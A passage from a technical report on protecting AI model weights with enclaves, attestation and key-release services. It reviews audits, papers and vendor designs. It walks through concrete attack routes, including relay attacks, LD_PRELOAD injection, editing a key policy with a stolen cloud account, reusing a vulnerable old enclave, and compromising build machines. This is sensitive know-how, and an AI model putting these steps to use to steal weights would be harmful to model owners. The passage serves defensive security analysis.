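The certificate chain shows that a real chip signed the report, but not that the chip's firmware is safe, so the verifier needs a separate rule about which versions to accept. WhatsApp's client checked AMD's patch level, but it took the number from the report, where compromised old firmware could have entered a newer number. Meta fixed this by reading the number from a certificate that AMD signs. Li and colleagues' cloud machine reported its platform status as OutOfDate, which their strict policy rejects, so they ran the experiments under a policy that accepts it. An owner who rents machines may face the same choice between rejecting a genuine enclave and accepting firmware that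 its maker considers outdated. The whole chain also depends on the signing key staying in the chip.

The public key in the report lets the owner check that the secure connection ends inside the enclave. If the host forwards a genuine report but connects the owner to its own server, the owner recomputes d with the host's public key, gets a different result and stops. The host can still pass the encrypted traffic along unchanged, but it can't read it.

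Li and colleagues tested the measurements with three normal boots and two tampered ones. In one tampered boot, they altered the program, which still reported its old name. In the other, they altered the boot settings. The checks caught both changes before either party released a secret. This small test confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but not that it would stop an attacker who looked for inputs that the measurement misses.

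### Tying the GPU to the CPU and the session

The weights are in a GPU most of the time, and the GPU produces its own report, separate from the CPU's. Gu and colleagues traced how software inside the confidential virtual machine checks the GPU's report.

The manufacturer burns an identity key into each NVIDIA GPU. When the GPU starts, it measures its security settings, derives an attestation key from the result, and certifies that key with the identity key. The checking software collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver. It replaces the top certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot substitute a false root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the others. Then it requests the GPU's attestation report, which contains 64 records of measurements. NVIDIA publishes signed lists of reference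 values for each driver and firmware version, and every record must match an allowed value.

A valid GPU report shows that a genuine GPU with known firmware is running in confidential mode somewhere. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that combines CPU and GPU attestation and uses the GPU's report for this purpose. But the owner also needs to know that this GPU is the one receiving the weights. If nothing ties the GPU's report to the CPU's, the host can obtain a valid report from a real GPU in another server and present it to a virtual machine connected to a device the host controls. Both reports would be genuine, and the virtual machine would send the weights to the wrong device.

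The remedy is to have the virtual machine check the GPU. Its software opens an encrypted session with the GPU, verifies that GPU's report, and sends nothing until the check succeeds. The CPU's report covers this software, so an owner who has verified the CPU knows that the virtual machine will check the GPU. Birkholz and colleagues describe the same arrangement for large network routers, in which one main module collects evidence from all the others and passes it on. Asad and Grunseid describe how, on Blackwell servers, the remote party verifies a TDX report and a GPU report together, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain has passed.

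Wang and colleagues still classify the combination of Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode as weak joint attestation. In their analysis, an attacker can misuse an accelerator's report if it is not bound to a particular user. Sending everything through the CPU's attestation also exposes the accelerator's identity and details of its trusted software.

Relay attacks can also happen between whole machines. *PRA-TLS* (2026) covers systems in which one program on a machine produces the evidence and a separate enclave answers the verifier. An attacker could forward the request for evidence to another legitimate machine and present that machine's valid report as the target's. To detect this, each component derives a secret key that depends on the machine it runs on. The evidence program encrypts the challenge with its key, and the enclave tries to decrypt it with its own. If they are on different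 machines, the keys differ and decryption fails.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) discusses two attacks on TLS connections that carry attestation reports. In a diversion attack, the attacker steers the connection to a different genuine enclave, perhaps one the attacker can reach with laboratory equipment. In a relay attack, the attacker opens a connection to the real enclave, copies the session details from its report into a separate connection with the client, and reads both. The relay attack works only if a private key leaks from the enclave or its trusted components, and under the paper's assumptions such a leak requires physical access. *TEE Anchor* therefore adds proof of which organisation owns the machine. Trail of Bits recommends a scheme with another defence, which is to attest after the opening handshake with a report that covers the handshake.

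### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report proves that a particular kind of chip measured particular software at startup. An owner who relies on the report to release weights still has to establish several other things by other means.

A hash doesn't show whether a program is harmless, because an approved loader with a bug still produces the expected measurement. Reviewers have to read the source code and confirm that the approved hash came from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which several parties independently compile the same source and should get identical files.

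A measurement also leaves out anything the software reads without hashing. The WhatsApp system loaded environment variables, short text settings for programs, after it took the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used one called LD_PRELOAD to make the system load malicious code, and the attestation would have remained valid. The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, in which the host describes the machine's hardware to the operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have listed a fake device there and gained access to the enclave's protected memory. Meta now restricts what the variables may contain and checks the tables during boot. These were two of 28 problems that Trail of Bits found, eight of them severe. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four in part, and chose not to fix eight minor ones.

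Software can also change after launch. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine's state may change immediately after it produces its evidence. A new report may not help, because its signature may still cover values that the machine recorded at boot. The practical answer is to limit what can change. Li and colleagues made the file system read-only, ran the service without administrator rights, switched off consoles and memory dumps, and restricted the loading of new kernel modules. The hash covers these restrictions because they are part of the measured image.

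The attestation report doesn't prove where the machine is. A genuine chip produces the same report in a guarded data centre as on an attacker's workbench, which matters because someone who physically possesses a machine can attack it in more ways. Birkholz and colleagues suggest accepting only listed devices, or having the owner run its own endorsement service for machines it possesses. Meta likewise had to restrict which individual CPUs its system would accept.

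The measurement identifies the weights only if it includes their hash, or if measured software checks them. A check can still fail if the program hashes a file and then passes the file's name to an AI library that opens it again, because an attacker who can write to the disk can swap the file in between. Li and colleagues avoid this by reading the file into memory once, hashing those bytes and giving the same bytes to the library.

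Knowing which weights are loaded matters more to users than to an owner worried about theft. The owner encrypted the weights and can use a form of encryption that reveals any alteration, but a user has no such assurance. According to the public registry *Is private inference real yet?*, on 5 May 2026 a client program detected an attested service answering with a Qwen model instead of DeepSeek-V3.1 by comparing the model's name with the one requested.

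### A gateway with a valid attestation

In August 2026, an outside audit of Venice, a commercial service that sells access to AI models, showed how far a valid attestation can fall short of the claims people make for it. One of Venice's options sends prompts through enclaves that Phala operates. The auditor, who developed an open-source program for connecting to the service, published the findings first in a shorter post under the name Juraj (2026) and five days later in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026).

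The user's computer encrypts each prompt with a public key from a TDX attestation, so Venice handles only ciphertext. A gateway enclave decrypts the prompt and forwards it to a second machine, a router, which passes it to a server with GPUs. The user checks only the gateway, but the gateway's code requires an attestation from the router and ties the connection to the key in that attestation. A user who has verified the gateway's code therefore has reason to believe that the gateway checks the router. The gateway also returns a signed receipt with a hash of the router's report. Bednar downloaded that report, checked it against Intel's certificates and found it valid.

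The attestation was genuine, but it covered less than a user might assume:

- The software on the GPU server, where the model runs, was not part of the measured claims, and neither were the weights.
- The gateway's start-up script could install a key for remote administrator login. The attestation did not show whether anyone had installed one.
- The gateway compiled its program at boot, using stored files that nobody had measured. A user could verify the source version but not the resulting program.
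- The gateway could refuse to forward a prompt if the router failed its check, but the operator had disabled this. A failed check went into the receipt and the prompt went ahead anyway.
- The gateway did not publish the challenge it had sent to the router, so an outsider could not rule out that the router's report was an old one.

Phala tells customers that the report proves "the application code (the AI model) has not been tampered with", but the audit contradicts that for the GPU server. The company's more careful guidance in *compliance and open source* lists challenge handling, connection binding and the refusal to forward after a failed check among the things to audit.

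Venice's customers want to protect their prompts, and Bednar still considers the service better for them than an ordinary provider's promise not to keep logs. The same arrangement would be unacceptable for an owner of secret weights. The GPU server holds the decrypted weights, and if its software is unmeasured, the owner cannot tell the approved loader from a program that copies the weights to a disk, even if the machines in front of it produce valid signatures. A missing hash of the weights would be a minor fault by comparison, since a substituted model gives a user different answers but does not leak the original.

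The audit took one person a few days, with some help from AI models. Andrew Miller's registry, which tests providers automatically every day, found similar gaps. In its May 2026 snapshot, 11 of 22 listed models returned a valid CPU report, and nine of those also had a valid GPU report. None of the 11 passed the check on the machine behind the gateway; seven failed it and four had no result. Many of the other 11 models did not respond or were no longer offered. The registry also found that Phala's development images allowed the operator to log in remotely. At another provider, NEAR, the gateway did verify that the next machine was an up-to-date TDX enclave, but the operator had set no list of approved software, so any program in such an enclave would pass. Even the positive results call for some caution, because the registry relies on a Phala tool that reads certain results from NVIDIA's and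 Intel's verification services without checking the signatures on them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of the answer

A provider can also prove a claim about its model mathematically, without an enclave or a chip maker's key, by using a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes how this works for language models. The provider publishes the model's architecture and a commitment to the weights (a short value, such as a hash, that fixes the weights without disclosing them). For each prompt, it returns an answer and a proof. The user then runs a check that passes only if weights matching the commitment, in the published architecture, produce that answer from that prompt.

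A zero-knowledge proof ties an answer to particular weights, which an enclave's report often fails to do, but it is slow to produce. Gong and colleagues cite zkLLM, which needs up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model of 13 billion weights, far smaller than the leading models, and zkGPT, which needs about 25 seconds for the much smaller GPT-2. A well-tuned enclave, by comparison, slows the service by a few per cent. The proofs are small, around 200 kilobytes for zkLLM. A provider can avoid delaying answers by producing proofs later, only for the answers that an auditor selects.

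Gong and colleagues also found that a valid proof does not show how large a model produced the answer. A dishonest provider can announce a large model but choose its weights so that many layers pass their input through unchanged, or so that only a small part of each wide layer carries any signal. The provider can then run a small model that gives the same answers. The proof is still valid because the large model with those weights would give the same output.

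The proof hides the weights from the person who checks it, but its main limitation for protecting them is that the machine computing the answer and the proof holds them in readable form. An administrator of that machine could copy the weights and still supply valid proofs. The owner of the weights can use such a proof to show customers which committed weights produced an answer, but needs attestation to learn what software is handling the weights on someone else's machine.

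## Releasing the key only to proven software

Attestation shows the owner what software is running, but it protects the weights only if something acts on the result. In an enclave service, the key service does this by holding the key to the weights and releasing it only to an enclave whose attestation meets its policy. Condition 3 requires that nobody can get the key any other way. Meeting this condition is harder than checking attestations, because somebody has to run the key service and somebody has to be able to change its policy.

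### Two keys instead of one

Owners commonly use envelope encryption, which takes two keys. A data key encrypts the weights. A key-encryption key then encrypts the data key, and the result, called the wrapped data key, can sit in ordinary storage beside the encrypted weights:

encrypted weights = E(data key, weights)

wrapped data key = E(key-encryption key, data key)

A data key is typically 32 bytes long, so the key service never has to handle terabytes of weights. The key-encryption key stays inside the service, which decrypts data keys on request but has no command for releasing the key-encryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a thief therefore needs permission under the key service's policy, rather than knowledge of the key.

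Using two keys also makes the key-encryption key easy to replace, because the owner only has to re-wrap the 32-byte data key and can leave the encrypted weights alone. But if someone has already learned the data key, the owner has to encrypt all the weights again under a new one, and the thief can still decrypt any old ciphertext they copied.

Encryption also does not protect readable copies left over from training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying those copies as soon as the encrypted version exists, or training the model inside an enclave and encrypting it there.

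### How much one key can encrypt

A common cipher for large files is AES-GCM, which hides data and also detects changes to it. Each encryption needs a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. From the key, the nonce and a 32-bit counter, the cipher computes a stream of unpredictable blocks of 16 bytes. It combines the stream with the file by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Two counter values are unavailable for data, so one nonce covers at most

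(2³² − 2) × 16 bytes = 68,719,476,704 bytes,

which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB. A 1 TB file is 14.55 times that size, so the owner has to split it into at least 15 pieces and encrypt each with its own nonce. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each needs 30.

Beyond the limit, the counter would start again and the stream would repeat. If the same four bits of stream, 0110, encrypt two parts of the file, 1010 and 0011, the ciphertexts are 1100 and 0101. XORing the ciphertexts cancels out the stream and leaves 1001, which is the XOR of the original parts. An attacker who can guess one part can then compute the other, and some parts of a weight file are easy to guess, such as its header or any layers left unchanged from a published model.

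In practice the pieces should be much smaller than 64 GiB. AES-GCM uses a tag computed over the whole piece to detect tampering, so the loader must process the entire piece before it knows whether someone has altered it. The tag should also cover the piece's position in the file so that the host can't swap two pieces unnoticed.

However, encrypting in smaller pieces uses up nonces faster. If software picks 96-bit nonces at random, the US standard for AES-GCM allows at most 2³² encryptions under one key, about 4.3 billion, to keep the chance of a repeat very low. Encrypting 1 TB in pieces of 4,096 bytes takes 244 million of them, so one key can encrypt the whole file only 17 times. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are large enough that an owner could realistically exceed the limit by mistake, especially by encrypting many models with one key or repeatedly re-encrypting the same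 model. An owner can avoid this by using a new data key each time, which only requires the key service to wrap another 32 bytes.

The standard's limits also apply to the encrypted link to a GPU. NVIDIA says operators of Hopper GPUs have to restart the virtual machine when the link reaches these limits.

### The release, step by step

In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an enclave that already holds the encrypted weights gets the data key as follows.

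1. The enclave makes a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in its closed memory.
2. It opens an encrypted connection to the key service, through the host, and sends the wrapped data key with an attestation that includes the new public key.
3. The key service checks the attestation's signature and compares the measurement with its policy.
4. If both are acceptable, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back.

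The enclave can now decrypt the data key and use it to decrypt the weights. The host carries every message but can't read the reply, and if it substitutes its own public key, the attestation's signature no longer matches. The host could also resend an old attestation, but the reply would then be encrypted with the old enclave's public key, so the host could read it only if the matching private key had leaked. A fresh challenge from the key service prevents the attack even in that case.

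The policy has to reject enclaves in debug mode, since an operator can look inside them. It also has to identify the right piece of software, which takes care in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a cluster of servers. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from Asad and Grunseid's company, Confidential AI, explains why. In the company's version of Kubernetes, each machine in the cluster is one confidential virtual machine, and its attestation covers what was there at launch. Kubernetes adds programs later, in units called pods, so two pods on one machine have the same attestation. A policy that checked only launch measurements would let either pod fetch the other's secrets, so the company had to create a separate identity for each workload and tie the key to it. A pod that runs a different program, or the approved program with different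 command-line settings, gets the encrypted weights but no key.

After releasing the data key, the key service has no control over the enclave that received it. The enclave keeps the key and the decrypted weights until it stops, and the host controls when it stops. If the owner withdraws permission, the change takes effect the next time an enclave requests the key.

### Where the key service runs

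The protection this protocol gives depends heavily on who runs the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it. The table assumes that the enclaves work as designed.

| Location of the key service | Who could still obtain the weights | What it takes to run |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service | The provider, and anyone who can edit the policy through the owner's account | Little work; some providers have built-in support for attestation |
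| A machine the owner controls | The owner's administrators, and anyone who breaks into that machine | The owner must protect the keys, check attestations correctly and secure a connection over an outside network |
| An enclave beside the model | Anyone who can get a malicious version of the key service approved | The owner must build the service and find a way to keep the key through restarts |

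With the first option, the cloud provider stores the encrypted weights and also runs the service that can decrypt them. The enclave still protects the weights from an intruder who has taken over a server, but not from the provider, which could bypass the policy and use the key. An owner who trusts the provider may accept this, but shouldn't claim that the provider has no access to the model.

Keeping the key on the owner's own machine separates it from the ciphertext, so an attacker has to break into two systems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this option eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, which seems too strong. It eliminates edits made through the cloud account, but the owner's machine also has a policy, and an attacker who takes over that machine can change that policy or read the key directly.

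RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 in effect require the third option, since the key must be created inside the enclave and stay there. But an enclave loses its memory when it stops, and some types have no protected storage that survives a restart. The owner can keep the key service running permanently and hold the key in its encrypted memory. If every copy of the service stops at once, however, the key is lost, and so are the weights unless there is another copy of them. Backing up the key outside the enclave would prevent this loss, but it would also create the exposure the owner wanted to avoid.

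Updating the key service changes its measurement, so the old version needs a rule for deciding when to give the new version the key. Anyone who can satisfy that rule can get the key, even if they can't read the enclave's memory.

### A stolen administrator account

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example in which every enclave works perfectly and the owner still loses the model. An AI company runs its service on Amazon's cloud, AWS, and uses AWS's key service with a policy that allows only the approved enclave to decrypt. An attacker steals the login of one of the company's cloud administrators, perhaps with a fake login page.

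1. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in the company's storage and downloads them. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours at a gigabit per second.
2. They look up which key in the key service protects the file.
3. They edit that key's policy to give themselves permission to decrypt.
4. They send the key service the wrapped data key. The request now meets the policy, so the service returns the data key.
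5. They decrypt the weights on their own computer.

The attacker doesn't have to contact the enclave, read its memory or exploit a bug in the loader. Capping the data that leaves the servers running the model wouldn't help either, because the attacker copies the encrypted weights from storage. With envelope encryption, the attacker needs only one request, for a 32-byte key, to decrypt them.

Anyone who can edit the key-release policy can, in practice, decrypt the model. That includes an attacker who has taken over an authorized person's laptop or obtained a program's leaked access token, and an employee recruited by a foreign service. To assess this risk, an owner should count the accounts that can change the policy as well as those that can use the key.

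### Approval, logs and time offline

One countermeasure is to require several people to approve a policy change. The key service can refuse a new policy unless it carries signatures from, for example, three of five named employees, each using a separate device. The stolen account in the example could then have downloaded the ciphertext but not authorised its decryption. This works only if the cloud administrator can't switch the requirement off.

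An owner can also divide the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. To make a secret recoverable by any two of three people, the owner draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret. If the secret is 5, the line might be y = 5 + 3x, and the three people receive the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two points determine the line and therefore the 5. One point is not enough, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems calculate modulo a large prime number so that a single point reveals nothing about the secret, and they use curves of higher degree to require more people.

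This method suits a key service inside an enclave because it also handles restarts. The service starts without a key. Each shareholder checks the service's attestation and sends a share, and the enclave combines the shares. At this stage, no single person or ordinary machine holds the whole key. However, enough shareholders must be available whenever the service restarts. They can also approve something harmful without understanding it, particularly if they all rely on the same compromised screen to see what they are approving.

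Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service to decrypt weights. The log should be short, because a loader needs the key only when it starts. If a release doesn't match a start the owner knows about, the owner has reason to investigate. In the AWS example, the log would show a policy change followed by a decryption request from outside the enclave, if the stolen account couldn't delete the entries. By then the attacker would have the data key. A log can prevent theft only if policy changes take effect after a delay long enough for someone to read the entry and cancel the change.

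For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave has to load the weights. If the weights are loaded once a week and the key service is online for an hour each time, an attacker can reach it for 1 hour in 168. This works best on a machine the model's owner controls. In a cloud provider's key service, the owner can disable a key, but an attacker with a stolen administrator account may be able to enable it again.

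Keeping the key service offline also suits a small, stable service better than a large one. Every new or restarted server needs the key and has to wait until the key service is online. Servers crash, so an owner with thousands of them would have to bring the key service online so often that the attacker would not have to wait long.

### Old versions that can still get the key

Suppose researchers find a bug in the approved loader that lets a malformed request run arbitrary code. The owner fixes it and adds the new version's measurement to the policy. If the old measurement is still in the policy, an attacker can exploit the bug even after the owner has updated every production server. The program isn't secret, so the attacker can get a copy of the old version and run it on a genuine chip, which produces a genuine attestation. The key service finds the measurement in the policy and releases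 the data key. The attacker then triggers the bug and reads the weights from inside the enclave.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The defence is to remove a version's permission when it goes out of use, and immediately if it has a security flaw. The same applies to outdated processor firmware.

Removing an old version's permission promptly conflicts with keeping the service running. During an update, old and new versions usually run side by side, and operators want to be able to return to the old one if the new one fails. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to approve the new measurements and "preserve rollback values", the measurements of the version they may need to restore. That is reasonable after a routine update, but after a security fix those values should be archived, because a key service that still accepts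 them will release the key to the flawed version.

A hostile host that stores the key service's data may be able to roll back the list of approved versions by restoring last month's copy, which still includes the vulnerable version. Encrypting the data doesn't prevent this, because the old copy is genuine. The key service needs some record that the host can't reset, such as a counter in protected hardware that increases with every policy change.

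### Encrypted weights stolen for later

In the threat model, an attacker can copy the encrypted weights but cannot use them at first. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the attacker can keep the copy until someone compromises the key service, or until advances in mathematics or quantum computing break the encryption. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

A large quantum computer would probably threaten the delivery of the data key more than the cipher on the weights. The best known quantum attack on a 256-bit AES key would need about 2¹²⁸ steps. Widely used forms of public-key encryption are much more vulnerable, and the enclave may use one of them to receive the data key. An attacker who records that exchange today could later recover the key with a large quantum computer and decrypt the weights, if they also have the encrypted copy. An owner can reduce this risk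 now by using public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers for both the connection and the sealed key.

Changing the key-encryption key after encrypted weights are stolen may not protect the stolen copy, because the thief may also have the old wrapped data key, which the old key-encryption key can still unwrap. The owner also has to destroy the old key-encryption key and all its backups. If nobody has obtained the data key by then, the stolen copy stays unreadable unless someone breaks the cipher or recovers the data key from a recorded exchange. Theft of encrypted weights is therefore worth treating as a security incident, even though it exposes nothing immediately.

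### NVIDIA's key broker

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a reference architecture for running a secret model on servers that someone else operates. Kata Containers starts each Kubernetes pod in its own small confidential virtual machine, so each pod is attested separately. This avoids the problem Confidential AI had with shared machines. Trustee, an open-source framework, acts as the key service.

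1. An agent inside the virtual machine contacts Trustee's key broker when the model needs its key.
2. The agent collects reports from the CPU and GPU and sends them to the broker, which passes them to an attestation service.
3. The attestation service compares the reports with a store of reference values. For some hardware it relies on a checking service run by NVIDIA or Intel.
4. If the reports pass, the broker gives the agent a token. The agent uses it to ask for the model's key.
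5. The broker fetches the key from a key management system and sends it to another component in the virtual machine, which makes it available to the program that runs the model.

The model can then be decrypted inside protected memory. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* adds that the reports must include a fresh challenge from the verifier, and that the verifier rejects unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features and revoked certificates.

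The same document assigns registration of reference values to the company that supplies the confidential-computing software and to the platform operator, who runs the servers. But the design is supposed to keep the weights from the platform operator, among others. An operator who could register values without a check could add the measurement of a program that copies the weights, and the broker would treat that program as approved. The model's owner defines the key-release policy, so it can prevent this by fixing the allowed measurements there or by approving every entry in the store.

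The location of the broker matters for the same reason. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* leaves open whether the broker runs inside or outside the operator's cluster. It also states that an external key management system is the operator's choice and that the general release doesn't cover it. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* is stricter and tells customers to install the company's own version of Trustee on a separate cluster in a trusted environment. If an owner is worried about theft, the platform operator shouldn't control that environment.

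NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists tests to run on an installation. An approved pod should receive a harmless sample key. A pod should receive nothing if someone has altered its program or launch settings, if its GPU is not in confidential mode, or if its certificates have expired. The model must fail to start if the broker is unreachable or the owner has disabled the key. The operator keeps a record of each decision, including the key's identifier and the policy version. These tests are useful for checking that the broker refuses what its policy forbids, but they don't cover a false reference value or a policy changed by someone with a stolen account. In both cases, the broker would be following its instructions.

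### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for the conditions under which a model's weights may be decrypted outside its developer's servers. A developer who licenses a model to a customer can write such conditions into a contract, but cannot technically enforce them after handing over the file. Under the standard, the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machines prove they meet conditions the developer has signed, and the developer can withdraw access later.

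Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes an exchange much like the one in NVIDIA's architecture. A key broker checks the CPU's attestation, and the GPU's if the conditions require one, then seals the decryption key to that launch of the program.

OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also reports that two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This is evidence that the build is reproducible, but it is not evidence about the protocol's security.

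The release is a preview for developers, and its public test suite covers much less than OPAQUE's own trials. The suite has 91 checks at four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10), which use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. The introductory demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in a single ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Passing all 91 checks therefore shows that the code follows the protocol's logic, but not that it would recognise a genuine H100 or reject a fake one. Developers have to test that on the machines they plan to use.

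Even a complete hardware test would not let the broker detect attestations forged with a signing key stolen from a chip. Help Net Security notes that OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers users to published research on physical attacks.

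## Signed code that cannot give the weights away

Once the key service has released the key, the program in the enclave can do whatever its code allows with the weights. Condition 4 requires that the program never write them out. Attestation identifies the program but can't establish that it meets this condition, so someone has to examine the source code and show that the program in the enclave was built from it.

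### Why the loader should be small

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several ways enclave software could expose the weights by accident. A bug in the code that reads requests or model files could let an attacker take over the loader. The loader also has to look up network addresses, open encrypted connections and contact the key service, all through an attacker-controlled host that can send malformed replies. Flaws in the Linux kernel or in an AI framework such as PyTorch could be just as damaging. They recommend starting from an empty container image (the package of files that a program runs with), adding only the libraries the loader needs, and auditing each one.

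Enclave images are normally unencrypted, so anyone with a copy can reverse-engineer the program. The loader can't contain any of the owner's secrets, so if the model's architecture is secret, the loader has to receive it as encrypted data along with the weights. A loader that receives the architecture as data can run many different models and may not need to change often. Fewer changes make it safer, because every new version needs another review and another entry in the key service's policy, and the owner has to remember to withdraw the old entry.

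### Anthropic's virtual accelerator

Anthropic's June 2025 outline describes an inference server built around such a loader. The loader runs on its own virtual machine, which the hypervisor isolates from the rest of the server. The rest of the server sends the loader encrypted requests and gets encrypted answers back. From there the loader looks like an accelerator, so Anthropic calls it a "virtual accelerator". Most of the server's software sits outside the loader and can change often because it never has access to decrypted data.

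The accelerator also needs programs that carry out the model's arithmetic. The loader accepts these programs only if Anthropic's build server has signed them. The signature certifies that several engineers have reviewed the code.

In this arrangement, attestation measures only the loader, which accepts any program the build server has signed. If someone gets a malicious program signed, it can run beside the decrypted weights without changing the loader's measurement, so the key service will still release the key. The build server and its signing key are therefore part of the trusted computing base, even though they are outside the enclave.

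Anthropic called the outline a sketch of its research and thought it was too soon to predict what designs or features would follow, though it was already working on such a system for its own use. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, described the joint paper as a step towards future deployment. A year later, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, called confidential computing "the control that protects the control" in the abstract of a conference talk. The abstract doesn't mention whether Anthropic serves its models this way. These statements show continued interest in the design but are not evidence that it is in use.

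Anthropic is also exploring having outside parties check the trusted code and run their own key servers. Those parties could refuse the key to a loader that Anthropic's staff had wrongly approved.

### From source code to running program

A change to the loader, or to a program that it runs, passes through four steps before it can touch the weights.

1. Engineers review the change and add it to the approved source code.
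2. An isolated machine compiles the source and packages the result.
3. A signing system checks that the review took place and signs the finished program.
4. The enclave's hardware measures the loader when it starts, and the loader checks the signature on each program it receives.

Attackers have the most to gain at the second step. If they control the build machine, they can insert code that reviewers never see because it isn't in the source. The later steps then help the attacker, because the altered program gets a genuine signature and the hardware measures it correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk that showed that build tools for SGX enclaves were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced them with malicious versions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn about saved templates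 for build machines, since malware in a template spreads to every machine that starts from it.

An attacker can also take over an engineer's workstation and add malicious code under that engineer's name. Requiring several reviewers helps because the code then has to get past people whose computers the attacker may not control.

If a cloud provider builds the loader, the model's owner can't be sure that the provider hasn't added a way to export the weights. An owner that builds its own loader avoids this problem but still has to protect its build server from break-ins.

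### Matching the program to its source

The table lists five methods for showing that a program matches its source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the first three, and the other two come from more recent work.

| Method | How someone checks the program | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | Compile the source again and compare the files byte for byte | The compiler and any other tools that both builds share |
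| Binary analysis | Inspect the finished program for anything that the source doesn't explain | The analyst's judgement |
| Independently built program | Use a program that an outside organisation has built and vouched for | That organisation and its evidence |
| Attested build | Check a signed report from an enclave that compiled the source | The enclave's hardware and the build tools inside it |
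| Proof of compilation | Check a mathematical proof that a particular compiler produced the program | The compiler and the proof system |

A reproducible build is the clearest check, because the files either match or they don't. An attacker would have to compromise both builds in the same way to get a malicious program through. But every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the container and the enclave image. Compilers often record the time or the name of the folder they ran in, and a single different byte changes the measurement.

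*They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) tested how often enclave software meets this standard. It covered 115 deployments, most of them for Intel SGX, from two cloud marketplaces and a public list of projects. Only 27 came with both source code and a reference to compare against. The researchers could compile 25 of these, and seven produced the right measurement. Three more did so after the developers supplied missing information. The other 105 deployments, or 91%, were not reproducible.

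Most of the causes the researchers could identify were mundane. One of Microsoft's frameworks matched only when they built it in the folder that the company's build server used. Gramine, the SGX library, needed the exact operating system and library versions of the original build. Enclave versions of the database MongoDB and the web server Nginx created a new security certificate during each build, so no two builds could match.

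Outside academia, three of the seven projects that used Bazel, Nix or Yocto were reproducible. These tools fix the exact version of everything that goes into a build. Only three of the 57 projects with no specified build system were reproducible. The numbers are small, and teams that care about reproducibility may be more likely to choose such tools, but the result fits the causes the researchers found. Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 SGX developers, ten of whom said they gave reproducibility no priority or did not consider it.

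The study suggests that an owner shouldn't assume ready-made enclave software is reproducible, though it offers little evidence about the private loaders of AI companies, since those companies can rebuild their own code internally. According to *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026), AWS's standard tool for building Nitro Enclaves generally doesn't produce reproducible builds. The paper's proof of concept replaces that tool with one based on Nix and identifies every dependency by its hash.

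Binary analysis is useful when a build can't be reproduced. An analyst can compile the source and use a tool such as BinDiff to find where the result differs from the published program. Most differences will be harmless, but the analyst has to explain every one, because a backdoor may need only one altered comparison in the code. When the owner and the cloud provider don't trust each other, it can help to have an outside organisation build the program, though that organisation still needs a reproducible build or binary analysis to support its assurances.

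*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes attested builds, which don't have to be reproducible. In an earlier design by Hugenroth and colleagues, a small program inside an enclave hashes the source, runs the build in a sandbox, and hashes the result. The sandbox is there to stop build scripts, which can run arbitrary code, from tampering with the program that records the hashes. The enclave then signs a report containing both hashes. Kettle, a tool from Confidential.ai, also records the dependencies, the compiler and the build environment. Anyone can check the report in moments without recompiling the source.

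A verifier still has to know that the enclave doing the build is running trustworthy software. Arko and Asad solve this by making Kettle itself reproducible, so that outsiders can rebuild it once and then rely on its reports for other programs. The method depends on the same kind of hardware that will later hold the weights, so someone with a stolen signing key could forge both the build report and the loader's attestation. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores proofs of compilation, which would not depend on that hardware but take a great deal of computation to produce for large programs.

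None of these methods shows that the source code is safe. If reviewers miss a line that writes the weights to a log file, the finished program will include that line and still pass every check, because it matches the source.

### Public logs of released versions

A signature shows that someone with the signing key approved a program, but not what else they approved. An attacker who stole the key, or an insider under pressure, could sign a special version for a single server, and everyone else would still see only the normal one.

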